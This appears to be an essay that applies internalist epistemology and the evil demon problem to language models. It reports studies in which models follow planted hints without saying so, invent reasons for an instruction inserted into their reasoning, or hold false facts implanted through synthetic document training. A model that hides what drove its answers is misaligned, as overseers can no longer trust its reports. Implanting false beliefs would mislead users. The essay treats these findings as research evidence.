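In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Suppose three copies of a model all answer "30 cm", and suppose again that they have beliefs.

The first copy has an answer sheet in its context window. It can consult the sentence giving the perimeter and any information on the sheet about its origin, such as the name of an examination board. These provide the same kind of reason as testimony. But unless the sheet includes the working, the model has no access to the reason the perimeter is 30 cm. Quoting the sheet also doesn't show that the model used it, since the model might have worked out the answer anyway.

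The second copy answers immediately from its weights. Its window contains only the question and then the answer, and the answer can't support itself. The model may have stored the fact that a right triangle can have sides of 5, 12 and 13, but that fact is no more visible in the text than your reasons for believing that Illinois was Lincoln's home state. If you ask the model for its reasons, it may write good ones, but that text will be new, and the model may have reconstructed the reasons instead of recalling them.

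The third copy writes a derivation first:

√(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

Each line is available while the model writes the next one. If the model also names the Pythagorean theorem, the text includes the rule that connects the sides to the answer. Egeland's Johnny had no access to the fact that his evidence supported his belief. The third copy comes closest to having that access, provided it understands what it has written.

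A model with a derivation in its context window may still not have used it. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their working and then silently correct it. For example, a model might give a triangle's longest side as 16 cm, then use 13 cm without comment when adding up the sides. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33 cm. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, reports that written steps influence answers more when a problem needs heavier computation and when developers have trained the model specifically for reasoning. A large model may not need written steps for an easy triangle problem.

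### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether written reasoning reveals what produced an answer by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which the correct option in a multiple-choice prompt always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, even when it led to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When Chen and colleagues used more explicit hints in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

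Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried Chen and colleagues' six types of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each type, and the hint always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as having influenced the model only if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times. Young then calculated

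faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all influenced answers).

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used had no strong relationship with its rate. The type of hint mattered more:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
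| A Stanford professor in the subject believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A, influenced too few answers for a comparison. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledgement was broader. A second method of judging the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any of these figures as the rate at which models report their reasons.

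Training can also change how openly a model acknowledges a hint. In examples from *CRoS* (2026), models trained in several ways all switched to a hinted wrong answer, but the one trained with the study's own method was more explicit about the hint. The problem isn't limited to hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model could answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of its two arguments must be bad, even if each looks sensible on its own.

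### Is an unmentioned hint inaccessible?

The hint in these experiments is text in the context window, and the model could usually repeat it if asked, so leaving it out of an answer doesn't show that the model lacked access to it. At most, the omission shows that the model lacked access to the fact that the hint changed its answer. Young's results suggest that even this may be too strong, because models often mention the hint in their reasoning and then leave it out of their answers. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

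Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took reasoning that left out an influential hint and replaced all of it with three dots. In many settings, this changed the model's answer in over 20% of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. In those cases, the text had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

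They also generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. If *c* out of *n* hinted answers mention it, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For a small Gemma model given the professor's opinion, the result approached 90% with 16 responses. It stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and extra responses made little difference with hints in metadata or visual marks. The Gemma result is less impressive than it sounds. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. For an internalist who requires only the ability to become aware of a justifier, though, even occasional mentions are relevant.

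Asking the model directly is a harder test. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted an instruction into the model's reasoning to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The reason given was either that the model hated humans or something more plausible. The obvious choice appeared over 99% of the time without the insertion and between 7 and 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the reason.

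Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the choice was missing. The models gave the hateful reason in only 1 to 18% of replies and the plausible one in 14 to 71%. Otherwise they tended to invent explanations, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. In one case, a model accurately described the hateful instruction in its private reasoning, so in that case at least it could still consult the instruction. The higher rates for plausible reasons also suggest that models sometimes withhold a reason because it sounds bad rather than because they can't find it.

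In a smaller comparison, Hao and colleagues put the same instruction either in the user's message or in the model's reasoning. The model attributed the instruction to the user in the first case and treated it as its own decision in the second. Similarly, if someone forged an entry in Otto's notebook, Otto could read the entry but couldn't tell from reading it that he hadn't written it.

### Good grounds that did not produce the answer

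Barez and colleagues set four conditions for reasoning text to explain an answer faithfully. The steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. An internalist who asks only whether a model *has* justification is mainly interested in something like the soundness condition. The other three bear on whether the model believes its answer on the basis of the stated reasons.

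Levy and colleagues give an example that separates the two questions, although they don't discuss justification. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from those before it:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A program may need a list of earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't reveal the program's method. Levy and colleagues use this example to argue that a model's written steps don't explain its computation. But someone who knows the method can use the list to check that 42 is correct, so the numbers are good grounds for the answer.

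A program that needs the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to calculate 42 could write them as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtract 10 from each when it reads the list. It would still reach 42, although the written numbers would be wrong. If models use private codes of this kind, a reader can't assume that the model finds the same grounds in the text as she does.

In many planted-hint cases, the grounds the model states are also worse than the ones it leaves out. A professor's opinion is fairly good evidence about her own subject, even when she is wrong. If a model follows her opinion and then invents a faulty derivation to support its answer, it gives a worse reason than the one in its context window.

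Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, a case that Barez and colleagues recount. The network used stored patterns, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. Once this explanation is in the context window, the model can check each step and so have a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. But it could not learn from those steps that it had used stored patterns.

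## Models trained on false text and the new evil demon problem

A model that checks the steps in its context window must rely on what it learned in training, and nothing inside the model guarantees that its training text was true. Epistemologists have long argued about whether a person in a similar predicament, whose sources deceive her about almost everything, can still be justified in her beliefs.

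### The deceived twin

Descartes imagined a demon who deceives him about the whole external world, including the sky, the earth and his own hands. As Egeland Harouny explains, this possibility seems to threaten knowledge. If your experiences would be exactly the same under the demon's influence, it's hard to see how you could learn from them what the world is really like. But the possibility doesn't seem to threaten justification in the same way. In 1983, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used this difference to argue against reliabilism, and Cohen developed the argument in 1984. It became known as the new evil demon problem, and it has four steps:

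1. You have a deceived twin whose experiences, apparent memories and reasoning match yours.
2. Your twin is as justified as you are in believing, for example, that there is a tree outside the window.
3. Your twin's ways of forming beliefs about the world almost always lead to false beliefs.
4. So a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

Simple reliabilism conflicts with this conclusion. Mentalism explains step 2, because M implies that mental duplicates have the same justification. The argument gives less reason to prefer mentalism to access internalism, though, since your twin can presumably discover the same things by reflecting as you can.

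Step 2 rests on an intuition that not everyone shares. Egeland Harouny mentions Peter Unger, who argued in 1975 that the demon would undermine justification too, and Jonathan Sutton and Timothy Williamson, who identify justification with knowledge, which your twin clearly lacks. Still, the intuition is widespread enough that most externalists feel they have to explain it.

Under mentalism, some of a victim's beliefs can be better justified than others. Cohen compared two victims of the demon, one who reasons carefully from her experiences and one who relies on guesswork and wishful thinking. Both are unreliable, so a simple reliabilist has to rate them alike, but the careful one seems better justified.

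Feldman and Conee's fifth pair of cases supports the same point without any difference in reasoning. Hilary's captors have recently removed his brain and put it in a vat, where they stimulate it so that his normal life seems to continue. He believes that he ate oatmeal yesterday. In one version, his recollection is faint, and oatmeal seems so unappetising to him that he can't think why he would have chosen it. In the other, he has a vivid memory of what seems to him a typical breakfast. In both versions the belief is false and his captors caused the memory, but the belief is well justified only in the second. Mentalism can explain the difference by the evidence in Hilary's mind.

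### Externalist replies

Williamson replies that your twin has an excuse, not a justification. On his view, the basic rule for belief is to believe only what you know. Your twin does what someone with a good general disposition to follow this rule would do, but she still breaks it. Clayton Littlejohn likewise holds that a false belief can't be justified, and that we mistake a reasonable person's excuse for a justification.

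Blamelessness alone is too weak to explain the intuition. A drugged man may be blameless for believing that his shoes are plotting against him, but the careful victim of the demon seems to be doing much better. Williamson can explain this contrast, because the drugged man isn't doing what a person with good dispositions would do. The dispute is then partly about which standard deserves the name "justification". An internalist can argue that the standard your twin meets is the one that matters when we ask what it is reasonable to believe from her perspective.

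In 1986 Goldman tried to save reliabilism by proposing that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is reliable in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Eyesight is reliable in those worlds, so your twin's belief about the tree is justified even though her experiences mislead her. But our general beliefs might be badly wrong, and then a process could count as justifying because it is reliable in worlds quite unlike the actual one. Goldman later gave up the proposal.

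In *The Evil Demon Inside*, Silins accepts the intuition about the twin but argues that neither accessibilism nor mentalism captures internalism. He states accessibilism as the thesis that if introspection and a priori reflection give two people justification to believe the same things, then they have justification to believe all the same things. Suppose introspection justifies you in believing that you *see* that the sun is shining. Your twin is constantly wrong about whether she is seeing anything, so an externalist can deny that introspection justifies her in believing that she sees it. You and your twin then differ in introspective justification, so the thesis doesn't apply to the two of you. The externalist can therefore accept accessibilism and still say that your twin's beliefs about the world are unjustified.

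Smithies's principle, J*p* ↔ JJ*p*, leaves the same gap, since it is compatible with your twin having justification at neither level.

The objection to mentalism uses a theory of colour experience on which you can have an experience of red only if your experiences of red reliably track red things. If the theory is true, mental duplicates must have equally reliable experiences of red. A reliabilist could then accept mentalism and still hold that reliability is what justifies beliefs.

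Silins therefore classifies theories by what they imply about systematic error. A view is externalist if it implies that victims of such error lack justification, and internalist if it doesn't. This usefully focuses on whether a source must lead to true beliefs to justify them. It also seems to make Goldman's normal-worlds theory a form of internalism, which is surprising for a theory that ties justification to reliability. Still, Silins's objections show that a mentalist who uses the new evil demon problem has to specify which mental states the duplicates share.

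### A lighthouse in four training sets

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so applying the problem to models extends their work. Suppose the lighthouse at Tarn Point, an invented place, shows a green light. Guidebooks, sailing charts and newspapers report this accurately, and developers train model A on a large body of text that includes these reports.

In another possible world, the light at Tarn Point is red. Hoaxers there have produced the same guidebooks, charts and newspapers, word for word. Developers train model B on this text, using the same network design, starting weights and document order as for model A. If every step of the calculation is the same, A and B end up with identical weights, and the same prompt produces the same activations in both. Asked about the light, both answer "green". Unlike exact duplicates of people, which philosophers can only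 imagine, exact duplicates of models are easy to make by copying a file.

If the models have beliefs, and if what happens inside a network determines its mental states, M implies that A and B are equally justified in believing that the light is green. It doesn't imply that either is justified, since they could be equal because neither has any justification.

A reliabilist can agree about this one fact. If the hoax covers only Tarn Point, learning from a large body of text is still a fairly reliable process in B's world, and B's belief could be justified but false. B would then be more like Smith, whose colleague pretended to own a Ford, than like the demon's victim. But a reliabilist who describes the process more narrowly, as learning about lighthouses from hoaxers, would conclude that B's belief is unjustified. Mentalism and simple reliabilism clearly conflict only if the hoax covers almost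 everything B has read.

The intuition about the twin may also be weaker for a model. When people judge that a deceived person is justified, they probably imagine themselves in her position, and it is unclear whether B has a position to imagine. It is also awkward to say that B has an excuse, because we normally excuse only those we could blame. Williamson's middle standard is easier to apply, since it requires only that B respond to the text as a system with good dispositions would.

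Suppose instead that the light is green, as in the first world, but someone changes "green" to "red" in every document about Tarn Point before training model C. C answers "red". Its weights differ from A's, and so does its belief about the lighthouse, if it has one. M compares only mental duplicates, so it implies nothing about how A and C compare. The new evil demon problem therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on altered text is as justified as the original.

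To compare A and C, a mentalist needs a more specific theory. Feldman and Conee prefer evidentialism, on which justification depends entirely on the evidence a person has. If the altered documents fit together and C has stored nothing that conflicts with them, C's evidence for "red" may be as good as A's evidence for "green". But suppose the editor missed a well-known song about the green lamp at Tarn Point, and C has stored the lyrics. C's evidence for "red" would then be weaker, as Hilary's evidence for his breakfast belief is when the oatmeal strikes him as out of character.

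M does apply to C in one way, because C has a possible duplicate. The duplicate, model D, trains on the same text in a world where the light is red and honest writers produced the text.

| Model | Colour of the light | Colour in the training text | Internal duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | Green | B |
| B | Red | Green | A |
| C | Green | Red | D |
| D | Red | Red | C |

M implies that C is exactly as justified as D, assuming again that the inside of a network fixes its mental states. A mentalist therefore can't object to C's belief merely because the editor's change made the text false. Any objection must also apply to D, such as that the belief conflicts with other things the model has stored.

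### How good is the analogy?

Training gives A and B sentences rather than the experiences the demon gives your twin, so they are closer to the two listeners who heard the same words, one from a careful observer and the other from a liar. Egeland Harouny argues that only a person's beliefs and perceptual experiences can justify her beliefs about the empirical world. A model trained only on text presumably has no perceptual experience of a lighthouse, so on his view only its other beliefs, such as beliefs about what guidebooks usually get right, could justify its belief about the light.

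Unlike a listener who has just heard testimony, all four models may also be like Sally, who forgot where she had read about broccoli. Feldman and Conee can treat a deceived model with no record of its sources as they treat Sally and Hilary, by considering only its present state.

The hardest problem comes from content externalism, the view that a thinker's surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but differs from it chemically. When the people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ, even if they are internally just like us. Bartholain contrasts this view with theories such as functionalism, on which a mind alone in the universe could share your mental states if it shared your functional organisation.

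Content externalism threatens the claim that duplicates have justification to believe the same things. If your deceived twin's words refer to different things from yours, she may be unable to form the belief you express with the same sentence. Bartholain suggests that internalists who accept content externalism could adopt a weaker thesis. Roughly, your twin would have justification for beliefs that neither of you could tell apart from yours, even if they aren't the same beliefs.

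How far this affects A and B depends on where the false text came from. If the hoaxers speak ordinary English and lie about a real lighthouse, "lighthouse" in their documents still means lighthouse, and B has a false belief about the colour of a real light. But if nobody in B's world had ever built a lighthouse or gone to sea, and a random program happened to print the whole corpus, nothing would connect B's words to lighthouses. B's sentence "The light at Tarn Point is green" might then be about something else, or about nothing.

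In that case A and B might differ mentally even though their weights are identical, and M would no longer apply to them. It might even be wrong to call B deceived, since a sentence that isn't about anything doesn't express a false belief. So fabricating more of a model's training text makes the model seem more like the demon's victim, but also makes it less certain that the model has the relevant beliefs. A mentalist can avoid the problem by counting only mental states determined entirely by what is inside the network, but then has to explain what those states represent.

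Hilary largely avoids this problem because his captors took him recently. He learned the word "oatmeal" in a world with oatmeal, and the word presumably still refers to oatmeal when he misremembers his breakfast. A model could be in a similar position if its developers trained it on ordinary text and then on false text.

### Experiments with implanted facts

Researchers do something very close to this in synthetic document finetuning. They take a model that has had ordinary training and train it further on documents, written by another model, that present a false claim as true. The result resembles model C, since the new text changes the weights.

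Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each, they wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, with background and consequences, and generated 40,000 documents that agreed with it. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts fell into four groups:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
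- False but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They tested whether the models used the implanted facts in tasks that didn't mention them. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. The models mostly used the implanted facts in these tasks, although they used the egregious ones less often. A persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) also worked well on these tasks.

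The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false claim over four turns. Models that had only been given the claim in a prompt often gave it up. Those trained on documents usually kept it, except for some egregiously false claims, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

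Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probes did the same for claims given in a prompt, which the models readily abandoned, so this result is weak evidence of belief.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes to catch the false ones, using every subject except the one they were testing. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers acknowledge that even if a probe can tell an implanted fact from a genuine one, this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted fact. The synthetic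 documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe might have detected those words instead.

These results fit what evidentialists would expect from altered text. A model has stored a great deal of physics that conflicts with an inverse cube law, but little that conflicts with a false claim about a recent event. The model trained on the false law used it to solve problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Like Hilary with his faint memory of oatmeal, it had evidence against its belief, so an evidentialist can say that the belief was poorly justified.

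However, the later paper *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that an implanted belief could pass behavioural tests like these and still fail to guide what the model learned from later training. This happened when the belief had to override an association the model already had, but documents that created a new association did guide later learning. This matters to a functionalist because part of a belief's role is to affect what someone concludes from new experience.

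### Does the model trust its documents?

Other experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that training is quite unlike accepting testimony. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or no identifiable source. This made no clear difference to how well training instilled the claims, whereas a sensible listener would usually give more weight to a source she had reason to trust.

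The researchers also labelled every document as false. A short notice described the document as an attempt to make models believe something untrue, and a longer version identified which parts were false. These notices weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked a model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. Either it didn't use this ability during training or it took in the claims anyway. The only training that prevented belief across all the groups of facts used conversations that told the model to pretend the claims were true.

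Being told that a text is false gives a reader no good reason to believe it. An internalist who thinks a belief keeps the justification it had when it was formed should therefore doubt that these models had any justification for their beliefs, even the plausible ones. Feldman and Conee would instead consider what evidence the model has now. If the model can still recall the warnings and connect them with the claim, the warnings count against believing it. If the model retains nothing of the warnings, it is in the same position as Sally after she forgot the tabloid.

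Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model treat any claim in a special field of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in that field for each document, and then tested it on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it had come from. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses showed belief, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model still abandoned these beliefs under pressure more easily than a belief implanted through documents about that fact alone.

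They then used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. These words were prominent in the original model when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the retrained model they were about as weak as when it recalled true facts. The same held for models trained on documents about one false fact, but only for that fact. This is some evidence that the models weren't silently rejecting what they said, although the absence of these words doesn't show that the models accepted it.

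Implanting a fact can also affect other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the difference. So C may not be a copy of A with only one belief changed.

### What the models could find by reflecting

An access internalist has little reason to distinguish A from B. The same question produces the same activations and the same answer in both, so B can access anything through introspection that A can. The exception is an access internalist who accepts content externalism, since A and B might then access different thoughts. The more important question for access internalism is whether either model can access anything that supports "green".

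When another model challenged them, the models with implanted facts sometimes supported those facts with details from the invented worlds in their training documents. Those details are presumably stored, and an access internalist can count them as accessible reasons if the model really draws on them. But Sutradhar and Roger's model made up authorities to support a claim it had only just received in its prompt. A fluent list of reasons is therefore poor evidence that the model had those reasons before anyone asked for them.

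Reflection also seems unlikely to reveal which beliefs came from false documents. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Models trained without the ordinary web pages and other precautions sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about equally often when asked for something *true* that they had recently learned, which suggests that the subject was merely prominent in their processing. Models trained with the precautions could hardly ever name it. Asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs worked better, probably because the synthetic documents had often described the claims as surprising.

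This need not be a problem for an access internalist who requires only awareness of reasons, since Hilary can't tell that his memory is artificial either. It is a problem for anyone who, like Hila, also requires awareness that one's way of forming beliefs is reliable. A would be no better off than C by that standard, because being trained on true text doesn't enable a model to tell that the text was true.

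Sutradhar and Roger's measure of success is also in tension with an access requirement. They counted a response as a failure if it mentioned that the fact came from the prompt, and in a further round of training they rewarded the model for leaving the source out. For their purposes, a model that cites its prompt hasn't fully absorbed the fact. But an access internalist may prefer that model, because it has identified a source that it and its user can assess.

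## The dilemma between strong and weak awareness

A model that cites its prompt has identified a source, but it may not have judged that the source supports its answer. Access internalists have to decide whether awareness of a justifier must include such a judgement. In *Justification without Awareness* (2006), Michael Bergmann argues that internalism fails either way.

He starts from a modest access requirement. A belief is justified only if something contributes to its justification and the believer is aware, or potentially aware, of that thing. Potential awareness is awareness the believer could gain by reflection alone. The requirement covers only some justifiers, and Hasan (2011) explains why in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism*. If believers had to be aware of every justifier, their awareness of the first would itself be a justifier, so they would have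 to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end.

Strong awareness of a justifier includes conceiving of it as relevant to the truth or justification of the belief, and weak awareness does not. Suppose you believe that it has rained because the pavement looks wet. If you take the way it looks as a sign of rain, you are strongly aware of your reason. If you notice the wet look but think only about slipping, you are weakly aware of it. Bergmann's argument then runs as follows:

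1. Internalism makes actual or potential awareness of some justifier necessary for any belief to be justified.
2. This awareness is either strong or weak.
3. If it is strong, internalism leads to a vicious regress, and so to radical scepticism.
4. If it is weak, internalism loses its main motive for requiring awareness at all.
5. We should not endorse a view that leads to radical scepticism or loses its main motive.
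6. So we should not endorse internalism.

Mentalists can reject premise 1, since they don't require awareness. In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Bergmann therefore treats mentalism as a third view alongside internalism and externalism. But he doesn't think mentalists are better off. According to Fumerton's review of *Justification Without Awareness*, Bergmann regards mentalism as a spurious form of internalism, because a view neutral about access can't explain the intuitions that made internalism attractive.

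### Three steps of the regress

Suppose you believe that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, because you remember that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Call this belief B1 and the two memories together X1. Strong awareness requires you to think that X1 is relevant to B1. Bergmann argues that this further thought must be justified, since an unjustified belief about what supports B1 could hardly help to justify it. So the further thought needs its own justifier, and you must be strongly aware of that one too. The first three steps are:

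- B2: X1 supports B1. The justifier for B2 is X2, your understanding that if Dallas is in Texas, then the capital of Texas is the capital of the state containing Dallas.
- B3: X2 supports the belief that X1 supports B1. The justifier for B3 is X3, perhaps your understanding that inferences of this kind never lead from truths to a falsehood.
- B4: X3 supports the belief that X2 supports the belief that X1 supports B1.

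In general, B(*n* + 1) is the belief that X(*n*) supports B(*n*). Each belief contains the one before it, so the beliefs become more complex as the series continues.

Bergmann considers two ways of making the requirement easier. One is to ask only for potential awareness. The other is to ask for nondoxastic awareness, which involves conceiving of the justifier as relevant without believing that it is. (Doxastic awareness involves the belief.) This gives four versions of strong awareness, which Gage (2015), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Subject's Perspective Objection*, sets out:

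| | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Doxastic | You justifiably believe every member of the series. | You could justifiably believe any member of the series by reflecting. |
| Nondoxastic | You justifiably conceive of every justifier in the series as relevant. | You could justifiably conceive of any justifier in the series as relevant by reflecting. |

Bergmann thinks that nobody can meet even the requirements on the right, because the later members are too complex for anyone to grasp. He also thinks it would be odd to demand justification for a belief but not for applying a concept, so the nondoxastic versions don't avoid the problem. In *Bergmann's dilemma*, Rogers and Matheson (2011) are less sure that merely conceiving of something requires justification, though their argument doesn't depend on this doubt.

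Some internalists can accept a degree of scepticism. Fumerton, for example, allows that we may lack good reasons for our beliefs about the external world. But this regress would also leave you unjustified in believing that you have a headache. It differs from Fumerton's scepticism because it implies that even a good reason fails if its owner can't form a thousandth-order belief about it. Premise 5 is therefore plausible as far as the regress is concerned.

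### The subject's perspective objection

The main motive for requiring awareness comes from cases like that of Norman, a clairvoyant who believes without evidence that the President is in New York. BonJour objects that from Norman's perspective "it is an accident that the belief is true." Bergmann generalizes this into the subject's perspective objection. If you aren't aware of anything that counts in favor of your belief, you can't tell it from a stray hunch. Its truth is then an accident from your perspective, so the belief is unjustified.

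Internalists use this objection against reliabilists. In *A Dilemma for Internalism*, a paper on the same argument, Bergmann claims that it also works against internalists who require only weak awareness. Suppose Jack sees a white ball and believes that there is a white ball in front of him. His visual experience causes the belief, and he is aware of the experience, but he doesn't conceive of it as having anything to do with the ball. Bergmann thinks the truth of Jack's belief is still an accident from Jack's perspective.

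In a variation on Norman's case, he feels a tingle whenever his clairvoyance is working but draws no conclusion from it. He is weakly aware of something that reliably accompanies true beliefs, but he seems no better placed to trust his belief about the President than he would be without the tingle.

Hasan treats such cases as a challenge, not a proof. They show that some kinds of weak awareness don't help, but the objection doesn't require the believer to apply the concept of relevance. Hasan also suggests that strong awareness can look necessary because BonJour described Norman as neglecting a duty to reflect critically on his beliefs, and once Norman reflects, he has to take some view about whether he has a reason. It doesn't follow that every belief needs such a view, especially beliefs about one's own present experience.

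Gage questions whether the objection is the only good reason to accept internalism, and mentions Huemer's argument that opposing views are self-defeating. The intuition about the demon's victim can't replace the Norman case as a reason to require awareness, because it supports mentalism at least as well.

### Acquaintance

One reply is that some weak awareness is so direct that it needs no judgement of relevance. On Fumerton's theory, you can be acquainted with a fact, which means that the fact itself is before your mind. Acquaintance is neither a belief nor a judgement. You are justified in believing that you have a headache if you have the thought while acquainted with the headache and with the correspondence between the two. Hasan argues that everything that makes your thought true is then before your mind, so its truth is not an accident from your perspective.

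Bergmann objects that Jack could be acquainted with an experience of red, and with its correspondence to his belief that he is having it, while regarding the experience as no more relevant to the belief than a mild pain in his knee. Hasan replies that if Jack merely has no opinion about relevance, he still has an ideal view of what makes his belief true. If instead a philosophical prankster has convinced Jack that the experience is irrelevant, this opinion may defeat his justification, meaning take it away, but acquaintance could still have provided it in the first place. And if an unjustified opinion can't defeat justification, Jack is still justified.

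Hasan's reply is convincing for beliefs about headaches, but it covers very few beliefs. He concedes that Jack's belief about the ball would also need principles for reasoning from experiences to objects, and that we would have to be able to justify those principles without relying on experience. He leaves open whether we have such principles. Beliefs about state capitals need them too. Fumerton also denies that his own theory is a form of access internalism, because it doesn't require access to the justification itself.

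A language model could use this reply only if it were acquainted with its own states. Attention could let a report depend directly on an earlier activation, but that dependence is causal, and Fumerton holds that acquaintance is a relation of its own kind, which no causal description captures. Even if a model had acquaintance, it would directly justify only beliefs such as "I am representing Texas", and the model would need further principles to justify the answer "Austin".

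Hasan also defends a version by Timothy McGrew, in which the belief is "I am having *this* experience" and attention to the experience fixes what "this" refers to. You can't grasp such a belief without being aware of what makes it true. A model would need to refer to an activation in the same way. A pointer set by a causal link wouldn't be enough, since you can point and say "that tomato" during a hallucination, when there is no tomato to refer to.

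### Seemings

A second way to defend weak awareness covers far more beliefs. According to Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, if something seems to you to be so, then, without defeaters, you have at least some justification for believing it. A seeming is an experience that presents its content as true. It differs from a belief, since the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion seem unequal even to people who believe they are equal.

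Rogers and Matheson describe seemings as felt inclinations to believe. They argue that if a proposition seems true to you, its truth won't surprise you and so isn't an accident from your perspective. McAllister, in *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism*, finds this too weak, because a felt push towards a belief doesn't obviously count in favour of its truth. On his account, a seeming feels like direct awareness that a thought matches reality, so having one includes being aware of something *as* relevant without applying any concept of relevance. Since this awareness involves no judgement, it needs no further judgement to justify it, and the regress doesn't start.

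Bergmann answers that a person could have a seeming and ignore it. In an example that Gage discusses, someone has pains that indicate a heart attack, but believes he is having one because he has just heard a song called "Heart Attack". Gage replies that this belief isn't based on the pains. He proposes that a belief's truth is not an accident from your perspective if you have a reason for the belief, base the belief on that reason, and don't believe that anything defeats it. Moretti and Piazza also think that Bergmann's thought experiment doesn't affect the view it is aimed at. They hold that seemings justify beliefs directly, and that only indirect justification faces the dilemma.

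Hasan has a more serious objection. Suppose it strongly seems to Norman that the President is in New York. Hasan thinks this seeming doesn't improve Norman's perspective at all. If Norman notices the seeming and treats it as evidence, he needs a reason to think that the truth of its content explains the seeming better than some illusion would.

McAllister replies that readers imagine Norman as an ordinary adult, who would know that people aren't clairvoyant and that the President is usually in Washington. This knowledge would defeat the seeming. To have no defeaters, Norman would have to know about as little of the world as a toddler, and McAllister thinks such a person's belief would no longer be an accident. The point about defeaters explains Hasan's intuition well, but it gives less positive support to seemings, because few people have firm intuitions about a clairvoyant with the knowledge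 of a toddler.

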